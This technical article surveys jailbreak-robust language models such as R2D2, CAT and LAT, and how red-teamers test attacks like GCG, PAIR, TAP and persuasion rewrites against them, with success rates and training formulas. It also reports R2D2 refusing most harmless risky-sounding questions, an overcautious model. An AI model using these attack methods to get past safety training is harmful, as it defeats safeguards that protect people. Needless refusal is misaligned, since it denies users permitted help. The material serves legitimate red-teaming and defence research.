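# Jailbreak-robust language models as targets for automated red-teaming

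## Background: why test attacks on models trained to resist them

Jailbreak-robust language models have extra training to resist jailbreaks, on top of the safety training that most released chatbots receive. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse, such as writing malware or election propaganda. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats jailbreaks as the language-model form of an older and still unsolved problem in machine learning, adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

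Developers train robust models to make their products safer. Researchers also use these models to test attack methods, reasoning that a robust model is harder to beat than an ordinary one. R2D2, a robust model from 2024, has been a target in many attack papers. More recently, developers have also used robust models as opponents for training stronger attackers.

### The parts of a test

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. People first red-teamed language models by hand, but *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) argues that manual work scales poorly and cannot explore the full range of situations a model might meet. Automated red-teaming uses software, often a second language model, to search for faults. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) calls it the standard way to find jailbreaks at scale.

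A test starts from a list of harmful requests, which researchers call behaviours. HarmBench, the most common list in this field, has 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only. The attack turns each request into one or more test cases, and the model under attack (the target) replies. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, then decides whether the reply counts as a success. HarmBench's judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that counts a reply as a success if the target exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to. Malware that does not run still counts, because the test measures whether the target refused rather than how well it programs.

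The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of test cases that worked. For a behaviour $y$, an attack $g$ and a target $f$, Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the test cases that $g$ produced, $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's reply up to $T$ tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads and writes), and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. HarmBench fixes $T$ at 512, because the length of the reply alone could move some earlier metrics by up to 30%. Averaging over behaviours gives the single percentage that papers print.

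An attack success rate (ASR) can hide how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two figures for an automated search called Shade: the fraction of attempts that drew a harmful response, and the fraction of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In several domains, including cyber and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios. A related figure is the worst-case ASR, the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack in a set succeeds.

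Tests also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates white-box access from two kinds of black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's weights, can watch its internal states and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can send any input and gets back either the probabilities of the output tokens or only the text. HarmBench adds transfer attacks, which the attacker builds against other models, without access to the target, and then reuses.

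### The main families of attack

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a string of tokens to the request and uses the target's gradients to improve that string until the target is likely to open its reply with agreement. It needs white-box access, and the suffix usually reads as gibberish.
- PAIR has an attacker language model rewrite the request, look at the target's reply and try again. TAP does the same along the branches of a tree.
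- Persuasion-style rewriting, of which PAP is the usual example, has a language model recast the request according to one of 40 stock persuasion strategies. It is cheap because it does without a long loop of refinement.
- Repeated sampling, or Best-of-N, draws $N$ candidates from an attacker and counts the request as broken if any one of them works.
- Embedding-space attacks change the vectors that represent the input inside the model and leave the words alone. They need the weights. The altered vectors generally match no text that a user could type, so these attacks matter mostly for training.

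*MIXAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training whose comparisons matter below, puts most of these under one formula. The attacker looks for

$$\hat{x}=\underset{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x)}{\arg\max}\;\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')$$

that is, for the input $x'$ that makes a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ most likely under a model with parameters $\theta$. The families differ in the set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ in which they search. For PAIR, TAP and PAP it is the set of rephrasings of the request $x$. For GCG it is the request followed by any string of $k$ tokens, and for embedding-space attacks it is a small ball around the request's vectors.

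Best-of-N fits less neatly, since it describes how to spend a budget and works with any source of candidates. In symbols, if $s(b,y_i)$ is 1 when the $i$-th reply fulfils behaviour $b$ and 0 otherwise, the attack as a whole scores

$$S_N(b)=\max_{1\le i\le N}s(b,y_i)$$

Having an attacker model write jailbreak prompts without a scaffold is often not the weakest method, even though it sounds like the crudest. Hu and colleagues tested this with a small attacker model against Llama-3-8B. It succeeded on 7.5% of requests with one attempt per request and on 49% with 120 attempts. PAIR and TAP, using the same attacker and the same 120 generations, succeeded on 15% and 7%, respectively.

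### Adversarial training

The basic way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which the field took over from work on image classifiers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a loop with two steps: search for inputs that break the model, then train the model on what the search found. Written as an optimisation problem, following *MIXAT*,

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{N}(x)}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}),y\big)\Big]$$

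The inner maximization finds the worst input in the allowed set $\mathcal{N}(x)$, the one with the highest loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters so that the model behaves safely on these worst inputs, on average over the training data $\mathcal{D}$. After each outer step, the old worst input may no longer work, so the search has to run again.

The formula requires safety on the worst input in $\mathcal{N}(x)$ but places no requirement on inputs outside that set. In practice the inner search is approximate, so the model trains on the worst input the search finds, which may be far from the worst in the set.

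With images both parts are tolerable. Pixel values are continuous, so a small step along the gradient gives another valid image. The allowed set is usually a small ball around the original picture, small enough that a person would see no difference. Cheap algorithms can search that ball, and Nasr and colleagues recall that they break image defences far more effectively than any human could. (Even so, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes image robustness as largely unsolved after a decade.)

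Text is harder to attack automatically than images. Tokens are discrete, so a gradient step lands between words and the attacker has to project it back to a real token. Small changes in wording can then shift the model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. Human experts routinely beat automated methods on text, while the reverse is true for images.

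The search is also slow. GCG in its original form runs 500 steps, with 512 queries to the target at each step, to optimise a 20-token suffix. Mazeika and colleagues put the time for one test case at 20 minutes against a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is barely practical for an evaluation, and impractical for adversarial training that starts GCG afresh for every example in every batch. Much of the history of robust models consists of ways to avoid this computation. Embedding-space attacks are the popular shortcut. The input is continuous inside the model, so searching there takes little computation, but the model is then trained on inputs that no user can send.

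An attacker on a language model can also use any text that produces the harmful reply, without keeping it close to an original input. Unlike an image classifier, which has a fixed list of labels, a language model can phrase a harmful answer in endless ways, so making one phrasing unlikely doesn't rule out the others. Training losses for language models therefore make the harmful reply less likely and a safe one more likely, and add a term on ordinary data to keep the model useful. Mazeika and colleagues describe the aim as restricting what the network can output, whereas adversarial training on images makes the network's response smoother.

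### What a robust target adds

One reason to test on a robust model is that attacks that perform similarly on a weak model can perform differently on a robust one. *MIXAT* provides a controlled comparison, using the same attacks and the same 40 HarmBench requests on models of the same size and family. Zephyr-7B is an open model tuned for helpfulness but not trained to avoid harmful output. R2D2 is its robust counterpart, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG suffixes. PAP-AT is Zephyr after training on persuasion-style rewrites.

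| Attack (ASR in %, *MIXAT*) | Zephyr-7B, undefended | R2D2 | PAP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 85 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 65 | 2.5 |
| TAP | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| GCG | 85 | 0 | 55 |
| At least one attack in the full set | 100 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

On undefended Zephyr, the four attacks succeed on 85% to 97.5% of the 40 requests, so the best and worst differ by five requests. PAIR ranks first, and anyone choosing an attack from these results would choose it. On R2D2, success rates range from 0 to 65%, a difference of 26 requests, and PAIR ranks third.

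Plain requests (top row) work on undefended Zephyr 85% of the time, exactly as often as TAP or GCG. Those two attacks may be excellent, but testing them on Zephyr can't show it because they have almost no room to improve on plain requests. Against R2D2, plain requests work in only three of 40 cases. PAP works in 26, so its rewriting clearly helps, while PAIR works in three, no better than asking directly.

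*MIXAT* ran its attacks three times on undefended Zephyr, and the ranking of GCG and PAIR changed between runs. GCG scored 85, 92.5 and 95%, while PAIR scored 97.5, 90 and 95%. The differences between attacks on the weak model are therefore mostly noise near the ceiling. There are no such repeats for R2D2, but there are some for CAT, a Zephyr model trained against embedding-space attacks, where PAIR scored 42.5, 17.5 and 5% in three runs. Scores near 0 or 100% were steadier. On that evidence, TAP's lead of three requests over PAIR on R2D2 is too small to rely on, but PAP's lead over GCG is more credible.

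Testing on a robust target also reveals which attacks work only on weakly defended models. Nasr and colleagues write that some automated attacks find adversarial inputs for undefended models and weak defences, but that automated attacks are much less effective than one might hope. *AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with its own method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model that invents attack strategies. The paper compares Auto-RT with few-shot sampling, which shows an attacker model four examples and asks for more. Each method's score is the average ASR of its best 100 strategies on requests held out from training. Auto-RT beat few-shot sampling on 15 of 16 targets, some by wide margins, such as 56.4% against 29.6% on Vicuna 7B. Only on R2D2 did sampling do better, with 27.2% against Auto-RT's 12.5%.

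Weak targets have also become less like the models people deploy. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran TAP and PAP against three Anthropic models over 7,826 harmful requests. The combined success rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. An 85% score on Zephyr is little help in predicting how an attack will do in that range. The ranking of attack families also differs between sets of targets. On the Anthropic models, fixed obfuscation, which disguises the request in a set way, had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt as they go. The *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covered seven models and found obfuscation the most successful family it tried, though it also warns that rankings of models change with how success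 is measured.

The remaining reason concerns training attackers. In reinforcement learning the attacker writes a batch of prompts, receives a reward for each and shifts towards those that did better than the rest. A common rule, which Hu and colleagues take as their starting point, gives prompt $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. If every prompt succeeds, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. A target that says yes to plain requests 85% of the time comes close to this, since it rewards a lazy prompt as much as an ingenious one. A robust target pays only for prompts that get past its training, and those are the ones worth learning from.

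The rule fails in the same way when no prompt succeeds. Hu and colleagues note that a simple pass-or-fail reward is almost always zero on hard behaviours. Liu and colleagues found that as targets became safer, the attacker drifted from trying to break the target to satisfying the side conditions in its reward, such as variety, because the judge marked nearly everything as safe. A harder target is therefore better for training an attacker only if the attacker sometimes succeeds.

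### Hard for whom?

The main worry about robust targets comes from the set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ in the min-max formula. A model trained on one set of attacks may resist those attacks but be no more robust than an ordinary model against others. A ranking of attacks tested on it would then reflect its training set, with the attacks least like that set at the top.

There is good evidence that this happens. Mazeika and colleagues reported in the paper that introduced R2D2 that its gains were smaller against methods unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, and suggested that training might need several diverse attacks. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) the split is almost total. GCG scored 0% on R2D2 and a random search over tokens 12%, while PAIR scored 98% and a transfer version of TAP 100%. The paper's explanation is that token-level attacks largely fail on models whose developers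 trained them against token-level attacks. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) started from the same suspicion, that R2D2 had learned to refuse one particular shape of prompt, and got past it with a prompt of another shape. (PAIR's 98% here and its 7.5% in *MIXAT* also show how little rates from different papers have to do with each other, even for an attack and a target of the same name.)

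The choice of requests can also reverse a ranking of attacks. *MIXAT* repeated part of its comparison on 40 harmful prompts from XSTest, a different question set. On HarmBench requests, PAP had been the most successful attack on R2D2, followed by TAP and then PAIR. On the XSTest prompts the order was reversed, with PAIR at 87.5%, TAP at 62.5% and PAP at 55%. PAIR scored 90% on undefended Zephyr with the same prompts, so R2D2's extra training gave almost no protection against PAIR on these requests.

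The clearest example in the table above is R2D2 and PAP-AT, which have the same worst-case ASR (77.5%) but are vulnerable to different attacks. R2D2 was trained on GCG suffixes, and GCG gets 0% on it while PAP gets 65%. PAP-AT was trained on persuasion rewrites, and PAP gets 2.5% on it while GCG gets 55%. A researcher who tested only on R2D2 would conclude that persuasion is the strong attack and suffix optimisation no longer works, and would conclude the opposite after testing only on PAP-AT.

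## R2D2: a model trained against optimised suffixes

In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, released HarmBench and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained to resist one of the benchmark's attacks. The chatbot is named after its training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2).

HarmBench was designed to help researchers develop attacks and defences together. Companies red-team a model so that they can fix it before release, yet hardly anyone had built automated attacks into training. With a shared benchmark, defenders could train models against the strongest known attacks, and red-teamers could then test their attacks on the hardened models.

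When attacks and defences are developed together, attackers and defenders can both learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Some earlier attacks used the same classifier to guide the search and to score the result. HarmBench therefore reserves 410 of its 510 behaviours for testing and 100 for development, with a separate judge for each. The test judge agreed with human labels in 93.2% of cases and the development judge in 88.6%. The development judge also made more than half of the test judge's 41 errors, so the separation is only partial. Both judges are still much better than the string matching used in earlier papers, which looks for stock refusal phrases. On replies that open with a refusal and then comply, string matching was right 45% of the time and HarmBench's test judge 96%.

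### What the benchmark contains

The 510 behaviours fall into four groups. Mazeika and colleagues call 200 of them standard behaviours, which are short, self-contained requests. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 are contextual requests that ask for something harmful based on a supplied passage of background material, and the remaining 110 come with an image. HarmBench includes contextual requests because a search engine can often answer the short ones. One of the researchers spent up to ten minutes on Google with each of 20 requests from AdvBench, an older list, and found answers to half of them. The same search found no answers to 20 contextual requests from HarmBench.

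Earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups, so nobody could rank their attacks. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models under one set of rules. They found no attack that worked well against every model and no model that held up well against every attack. Robustness was about the same in the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of a model family, but differed greatly between families. They concluded that robustness depends far more on training than on size, so changing the training was the natural way to try to improve it.

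The comparison covers models without the filters that companies put around them. Mazeika and colleagues reasoned that testing a filter requires an attack designed for it, whereas existing attacks can more easily show how robust a model is. But existing attacks turned out to be a poor measure of R2D2's robustness.

### Fixed prompts had failed

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG, expresses doubt about defences of this kind. According to the paper, people almost never use the best such defences in computer vision because they take too much computation, make the model worse at its ordinary tasks and stop only a narrow class of attacks.

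The first attempt on chatbots did not change that view. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, judged that adversarial training on GCG's own output would take too much computation, so they used a fixed collection of attack prompts written by people. While fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions, they replaced a fifth of the examples with these prompts and trained the model to refuse them. They then attacked it with suffixes that GCG had optimised on two other models. The attack succeeded 96% of the time both with ordinary training and with the attack prompts mixed in. It succeeded 95% of the time when they added the prompts in a later round of training, to a model that already followed instructions.

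Training did make that last model slightly better at refusing plain harmful requests, which succeeded 89% of the time instead of 95%, but adding the suffix cancelled this gain. Jain and colleagues also tried training the model away from the harmful replies in the collection while training it towards refusals. The resulting model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm", and with fewer harmful prompts in the training mix it repeated a single token. They left open whether real adversarial training could be approximated with less compute.

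### How R2D2 trains

R2D2 is one such approximation. It starts from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model without chat training, and keeps a pool of 180 test cases throughout training. Each test case pairs a prompt $x_i$, which GCG can alter, with a target string $t_i$, the opening of a harmful reply. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw 8 test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run 5 steps of GCG on each, against the model as it currently stands. GCG changes $x_i$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}}=-\log f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)$, where $f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the target string.
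3. Put the altered prompts back in the pool, compute the training losses on them and update the model.
4. After every 50 iterations, reset 20% of the pool, so that the prompts do not all end up alike.

The full run has 500 iterations. Two of the losses concern the attack prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i)$$

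The away loss makes the harmful opening less likely, and the toward loss makes a fixed refusal, $t_{\text{refusal}}$, more likely. A third loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a large set of harmless conversations, and is meant to keep the model useful. Each update reduces the unweighted sum of the three.

The away loss cannot fall below zero. If the model gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 0.01, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss. Jain and colleagues' version, which raised the ordinary loss on a harmful reply, has no lower limit and keeps rewarding the model for making that reply less likely. This may partly explain why their model collapsed and R2D2 did not.

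### What the pool saves

R2D2's training run used 8 test cases in each of 500 iterations, or 4,000 in all. Making each one from scratch would take 20 minutes on an A100 processor, or more than 1,300 hours for all of them. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s, which is 128 processor-hours.

R2D2 saves computation by keeping its prompts between iterations, an idea that Mazeika and colleagues took from fast adversarial training on images. Each update changes the model only a little, so a few steps of GCG can adapt a suffix that nearly worked some iterations ago. However, the model trains against weaker attacks than standard GCG would produce. Each place in the pool is selected about 22 times during training and gets about 110 GCG steps in total, with resets along the way, while a standard GCG attack runs 500 steps on a single suffix.

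R2D2 still takes far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, count 2,566 forward passes per training step, where ordinary fine-tuning needs one. That figure matches five GCG steps of 513 passes each, plus one pass for the training itself. They also tried the method on Gemma 7B, a Google model, but gave up because of memory problems and unstable training. Later methods such as CAT and LAT avoid most of this computation by perturbing the model's internal numbers instead of searching over tokens.

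### Results against GCG and other attacks

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against R2D2 and 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which belongs to the family that had resisted GCG best until then. The table below uses Mazeika and colleagues' full results, where GCG's success rate against R2D2 is 5.5% because the set of requests is slightly different. Zephyr-7B is the natural comparison because R2D2 shares its base model and reuses its fine-tuning code.

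| Attack (ASR in %, HarmBench's 400 text behaviours) | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| GBDA, another suffix optimiser | 62.8 | 0.2 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such templates | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| Zero-shot prompts from an attacker model | 60.0 | 7.2 |
| PAP | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| Few-shot prompts, selected against the target | 62.0 | 43.5 |
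| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 does better than Zephyr on every row, but the size of the improvement varies widely. It reduces GCG's successes by more than 90%, PAIR's by less than 20% and TAP's by less than 10%. Mazeika and colleagues take the results as evidence that adversarial training can give broad protection, but these differences suggest that the protection is narrower.

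By average ASR over all attacks, R2D2 was the third most robust model, behind two versions of Llama 2 Chat. That ranking overstates its robustness, because 7 of the 16 text attacks optimise suffixes, which is the kind of attack R2D2 was trained on. On those seven, R2D2's average ASR is about 3% and Llama 2 7B Chat's is about 14%. On the other nine, R2D2's is about 31% and Llama 2 7B Chat's is about 4%. So Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training and several rounds of manual red-teaming, was far harder to jailbreak than R2D2 except with optimised suffixes.

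### Why the protection is uneven

GCG can only succeed by making the target string likely, and the away loss trains the model to make that string unlikely. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG on the finished model, the attack could not lower its loss even with many steps. The other suffix optimisers search through the same kind of input with different algorithms, so their near-zero scores largely repeat the GCG result.

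PAIR and TAP do not depend on a particular opening, and they count any harmful answer as a success. Neither the reworded request nor the answer needs to resemble anything in the training pool. R2D2 resists jailbreak templates fairly well, and these insert the original request unchanged, which suggests that rewording helps PAIR and TAP succeed. But feedback from the target seems to matter at least as much, because R2D2 also stops most of the attacks in the zero-shot row, where an attacker model writes new prompts without that feedback.

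R2D2's robustness also depends on the kind of request. GCG scored 0% on R2D2 for the standard behaviours and 21% for the contextual ones. Without any attack, R2D2 complied with 1% of the standard requests and 48% of the contextual ones. Most models comply more often with contextual requests, but few show a gap this wide. The gap may arise because a page of pasted material followed by a question looks too different from the prompts in the pool.

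Later experiments with the same recipe gave mixed results. Yu and colleagues applied it to two more chat models and added a control that the original paper lacked, refusal training on harmful requests and refusals with no attack. On Mistral 7B, refusal training alone cut PAIR's success from 69.7% to 43.4%, and R2D2 brought it only slightly lower, to 39.5%. GCG's success fell from 63.5% to 57.5% with refusal training and to 22.7% with R2D2. On this model, then, training on GCG prompts protected against GCG but added little protection against PAIR, as the narrow reading predicts. On Llama 3 8B, by contrast, refusal training changed almost nothing, and R2D2 then helped more against PAIR (29.1% to 19.4%) than against GCG (28.3% to 22.5%). GCG still succeeded over 20% of the time on both models, so the recipe does not reliably reproduce the near-immunity of the original.

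*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) trained three models of 500 million to 4 billion parameters with R2D2. The training reduced PAIR's success rate from 73%–87% to 10%–34%, a much better result than in the original paper. It had little effect on Crescendo, an attack that works up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation. Crescendo's success rates were 37%, 46% and 47% before the training, and 34%, 46% and 46% afterwards. R2D2's training pool contains only single prompts, so it includes nothing like a conversation that gradually turns harmful.

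These experiments support Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion that a robust model may need several different attacks in its training. PAIR resistance improved a lot in some models and hardly at all in others, so the results don't support a simple rule about which other attacks GCG training will protect against.

### The cost in usefulness

The original paper reported that robustness training slightly reduced general performance. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation and general knowledge out of 10, R2D2 got 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model from the same base, got 6.5. Zephyr scored 7.34, but it had an extra stage of training on human-style preferences that R2D2 skipped, so Mazeika and colleagues did not attribute that gap to robustness training.

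MT-Bench asks ordinary questions, so a model that refuses anything faintly suspicious can still do well on it. *MIXAT* measured over-refusal directly with XSTest, which asks harmless questions that sound risky, such as how to kill a computer process. R2D2 answered 33.6% of them, compared with 98.8% for undefended Zephyr. On a separate set of harmless requests, R2D2 scored 30% and Zephyr scored 100%. R2D2's low scores came from refusals rather than lost knowledge, since the two models scored within a tenth of a point of each other on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

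This is unsurprising given the losses. The toward loss pulls the model towards one stock refusal, and only a set of ordinary conversations pulls the other way. Those would contain few questions that sound dangerous but aren't, so the model has little to learn the boundary from. Yu and colleagues put 150 XSTest questions in their training data, and their R2D2 models answered 80% and 90% of the test questions, so a few borderline examples may help a lot. *MIXAT*'s PAP-AT model, which trained on persuasion-style rewrites, answered 94% of the XSTest questions with the same worst-case ASR as R2D2. R2D2's level of protection therefore did not require refusing two thirds of risky-sounding questions.

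Over-refusal also affects how to interpret the robustness results, because R2D2's low attack success rates come partly from a general readiness to refuse. A company could not offer customers a model that refuses so readily. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) found that several later robust models also lower their attack success rates partly by refusing too much.

### R2D2 as a target for new attacks

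R2D2 was a useful target for people developing attacks. They could download its weights, which white-box attacks need, and compare their results with HarmBench's published figures for the same model. Most importantly, GCG, the baseline that new attacks had to beat, had a success rate close to zero on R2D2, so a new method could improve on it with even a modest success rate.

*LatentBreak* (2025), a typical example, presents an attack that uses the target's internal representations as feedback, and tests it on 159 of HarmBench's standard behaviours. On Mistral 7B, the attack succeeded on 75.5% of requests, compared with 94.3% for AutoDAN. On R2D2, it succeeded on 22.0%, compared with 8.8% for AutoDAN and 0% for GCG. Testing on Mistral alone would have made the new attack look weaker than AutoDAN. The results also show the limits of R2D2 as a hard target, because LatentBreak succeeded on only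 10.7% of requests against Llama 2 7B, an ordinary chat model.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* got past R2D2 as early as 2024 by changing the shape of the prompt, as the previous section described. This is a problem for Mazeika and colleagues' reasoning about existing sets of attacks. Their 18 methods did show that R2D2 was weak against rewording, but a model, like a filter, can score well on a fixed set and still fail against an attack designed for it.

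R2D2 was still a regular target in 2025, in *LatentBreak*, *AUTO-RT*, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* and *MIXAT*. In 2026 it looks more like a baseline for new defences. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares a new training method with R2D2, CAT and LAT, mainly using suffix attacks, which R2D2 resists best. It trains its own models with a version of the R2D2 recipe and does not test the 2024 chatbot.

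Recent attack papers tend to use other targets. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) uses ordinary chat models and treats Llama 2 7B as the robust one; its attack needed 173 iterations on average to break that model and 12 to break Vicuna. *DARWIN* (2026) attacks four frontier models and two guardrails, which are separate models that screen prompts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attacks the three Anthropic models mentioned in the previous section. Even these differ widely, with a single persuasive rewrite succeeding in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. These few papers don't prove that nobody uses R2D2 any more, but the reason for the shift is clear. Two years ago, researchers had few models to choose from that usually refused under attack, and now the leading companies sell them.

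HarmBench's list of requests has lasted better than the model released with it. *DARWIN* uses the list, and so does *ATTCK-R* (October 2026), which runs a new attack on 400 of the requests. GCG and embedding-space attacks need gradients, and commercial models don't give access to the weights required to compute them, so anyone who studies these attacks still needs an open robust model. Since 2024, researchers have produced several that cost much less to train than R2D2.

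## CAT and LAT: models trained against perturbed embeddings and activations

R2D2 spends nearly all its training computation searching for suffixes, which is slow because words are discrete. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) and latent adversarial training (LAT), both from 2024, avoid this search by attacking the vectors that a model computes from the words, where any small gradient step gives a usable attack. Training then takes far less computation, but the model trains on inputs that nobody can type, so its resistance to real prompts has to be tested separately.

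### Attacking vectors instead of words

A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then adds its output to these vectors, and researchers call the updated vectors activations. Every step is differentiable, so one backward pass can compute how to shift all the numbers at once to make a chosen reply more likely.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced CAT. It leaves the words of a harmful request $x$ alone and adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token. The attack looks for the additions that make a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ most likely:

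$$\delta^*=\underset{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is relative to the average length of the model's embeddings: 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2, and 0.075 for Zephyr. Ten gradient steps find an approximate $\delta^*$, and the model then trains on

$$\min_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})\in\mathcal{D}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)-\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

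In the first expectation, $y$ is always the same short refusal. Training makes this refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The last term is ordinary training on UltraChat, which keeps the model useful. It uses seven harmless conversations for every harmful request.

Unlike R2D2's away loss, CAT's has no lower bound. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version but could not get a model that was both robust and useful. They kept the unbounded loss and added a cut-off, past which further improvement counts for almost nothing. They also tested a variant called CAPO, which needs no harmless conversations. CAPO compares the model with the original model and aims for a fixed gap between refusal and harmful reply instead of widening it indefinitely.

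Two months later, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack to the hidden layers. They reasoned that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities, and that training under attack in the hidden layers, where models represent text more abstractly, might remove them. Earlier LAT was untargeted, meaning that the attack only pushed the model away from the right answer. In targeted LAT it pushes towards a particular harmful answer $r$ as well as away from the refusal $c$:

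$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(r\mid h(x)+\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid h(x)+\delta)\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ stands for the activations at the attacked layer. The model's own loss is the same expression with $r$ and $c$ swapped, plus a term for harmless prompts. For Llama 2 that term was ordinary training on UltraChat. For Llama 3 it was a KL penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}=\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

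which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the frozen original, $\theta^*$. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that a capable model would lose ability by imitating UltraChat replies worse than its own, and the penalty asks it only to stay as it was.

### One training step

A LAT step starts with a batch of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The program runs each request through the model and perturbs the activations at several layers, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. It perturbs only the positions of the request, because the attack and the defence train on different answers. It then measures how likely the harmful answer is and uses the gradient to adjust the perturbations to make that answer more likely, shrinking any that exceed their limit. The program repeats this process while keeping the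 model's weights fixed.

Next, the program holds the perturbations fixed and updates the weights to make the model more likely to refuse despite them. The same update includes the loss on unperturbed harmless prompts. The program then discards the perturbations and draws new requests. A CAT step is the same, except that the attack perturbs only the embeddings.

Sheshadri and colleagues attacked the embeddings together with layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) later reimplemented the method with 16 gradient steps per attack, a limit of 6.0 on the perturbation's length, and four weight updates between attacks.

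### How much computation this saves

Papers in this area measure compute by counting forward and backward passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes for R2D2 to update one attack and 20 for CAT to make one. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs 165.6 million passes and CAT needs 234,000, a ratio of about 700. (The paper's headline ratio of 299 compares R2D2 with CAPO, which needs more passes than CAT because it attacks every example in a batch.) Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar ratio between R2D2 and LAT, with R2D2 taking 6,558 times as much compute as plain refusal training and LAT taking 9 times as much.

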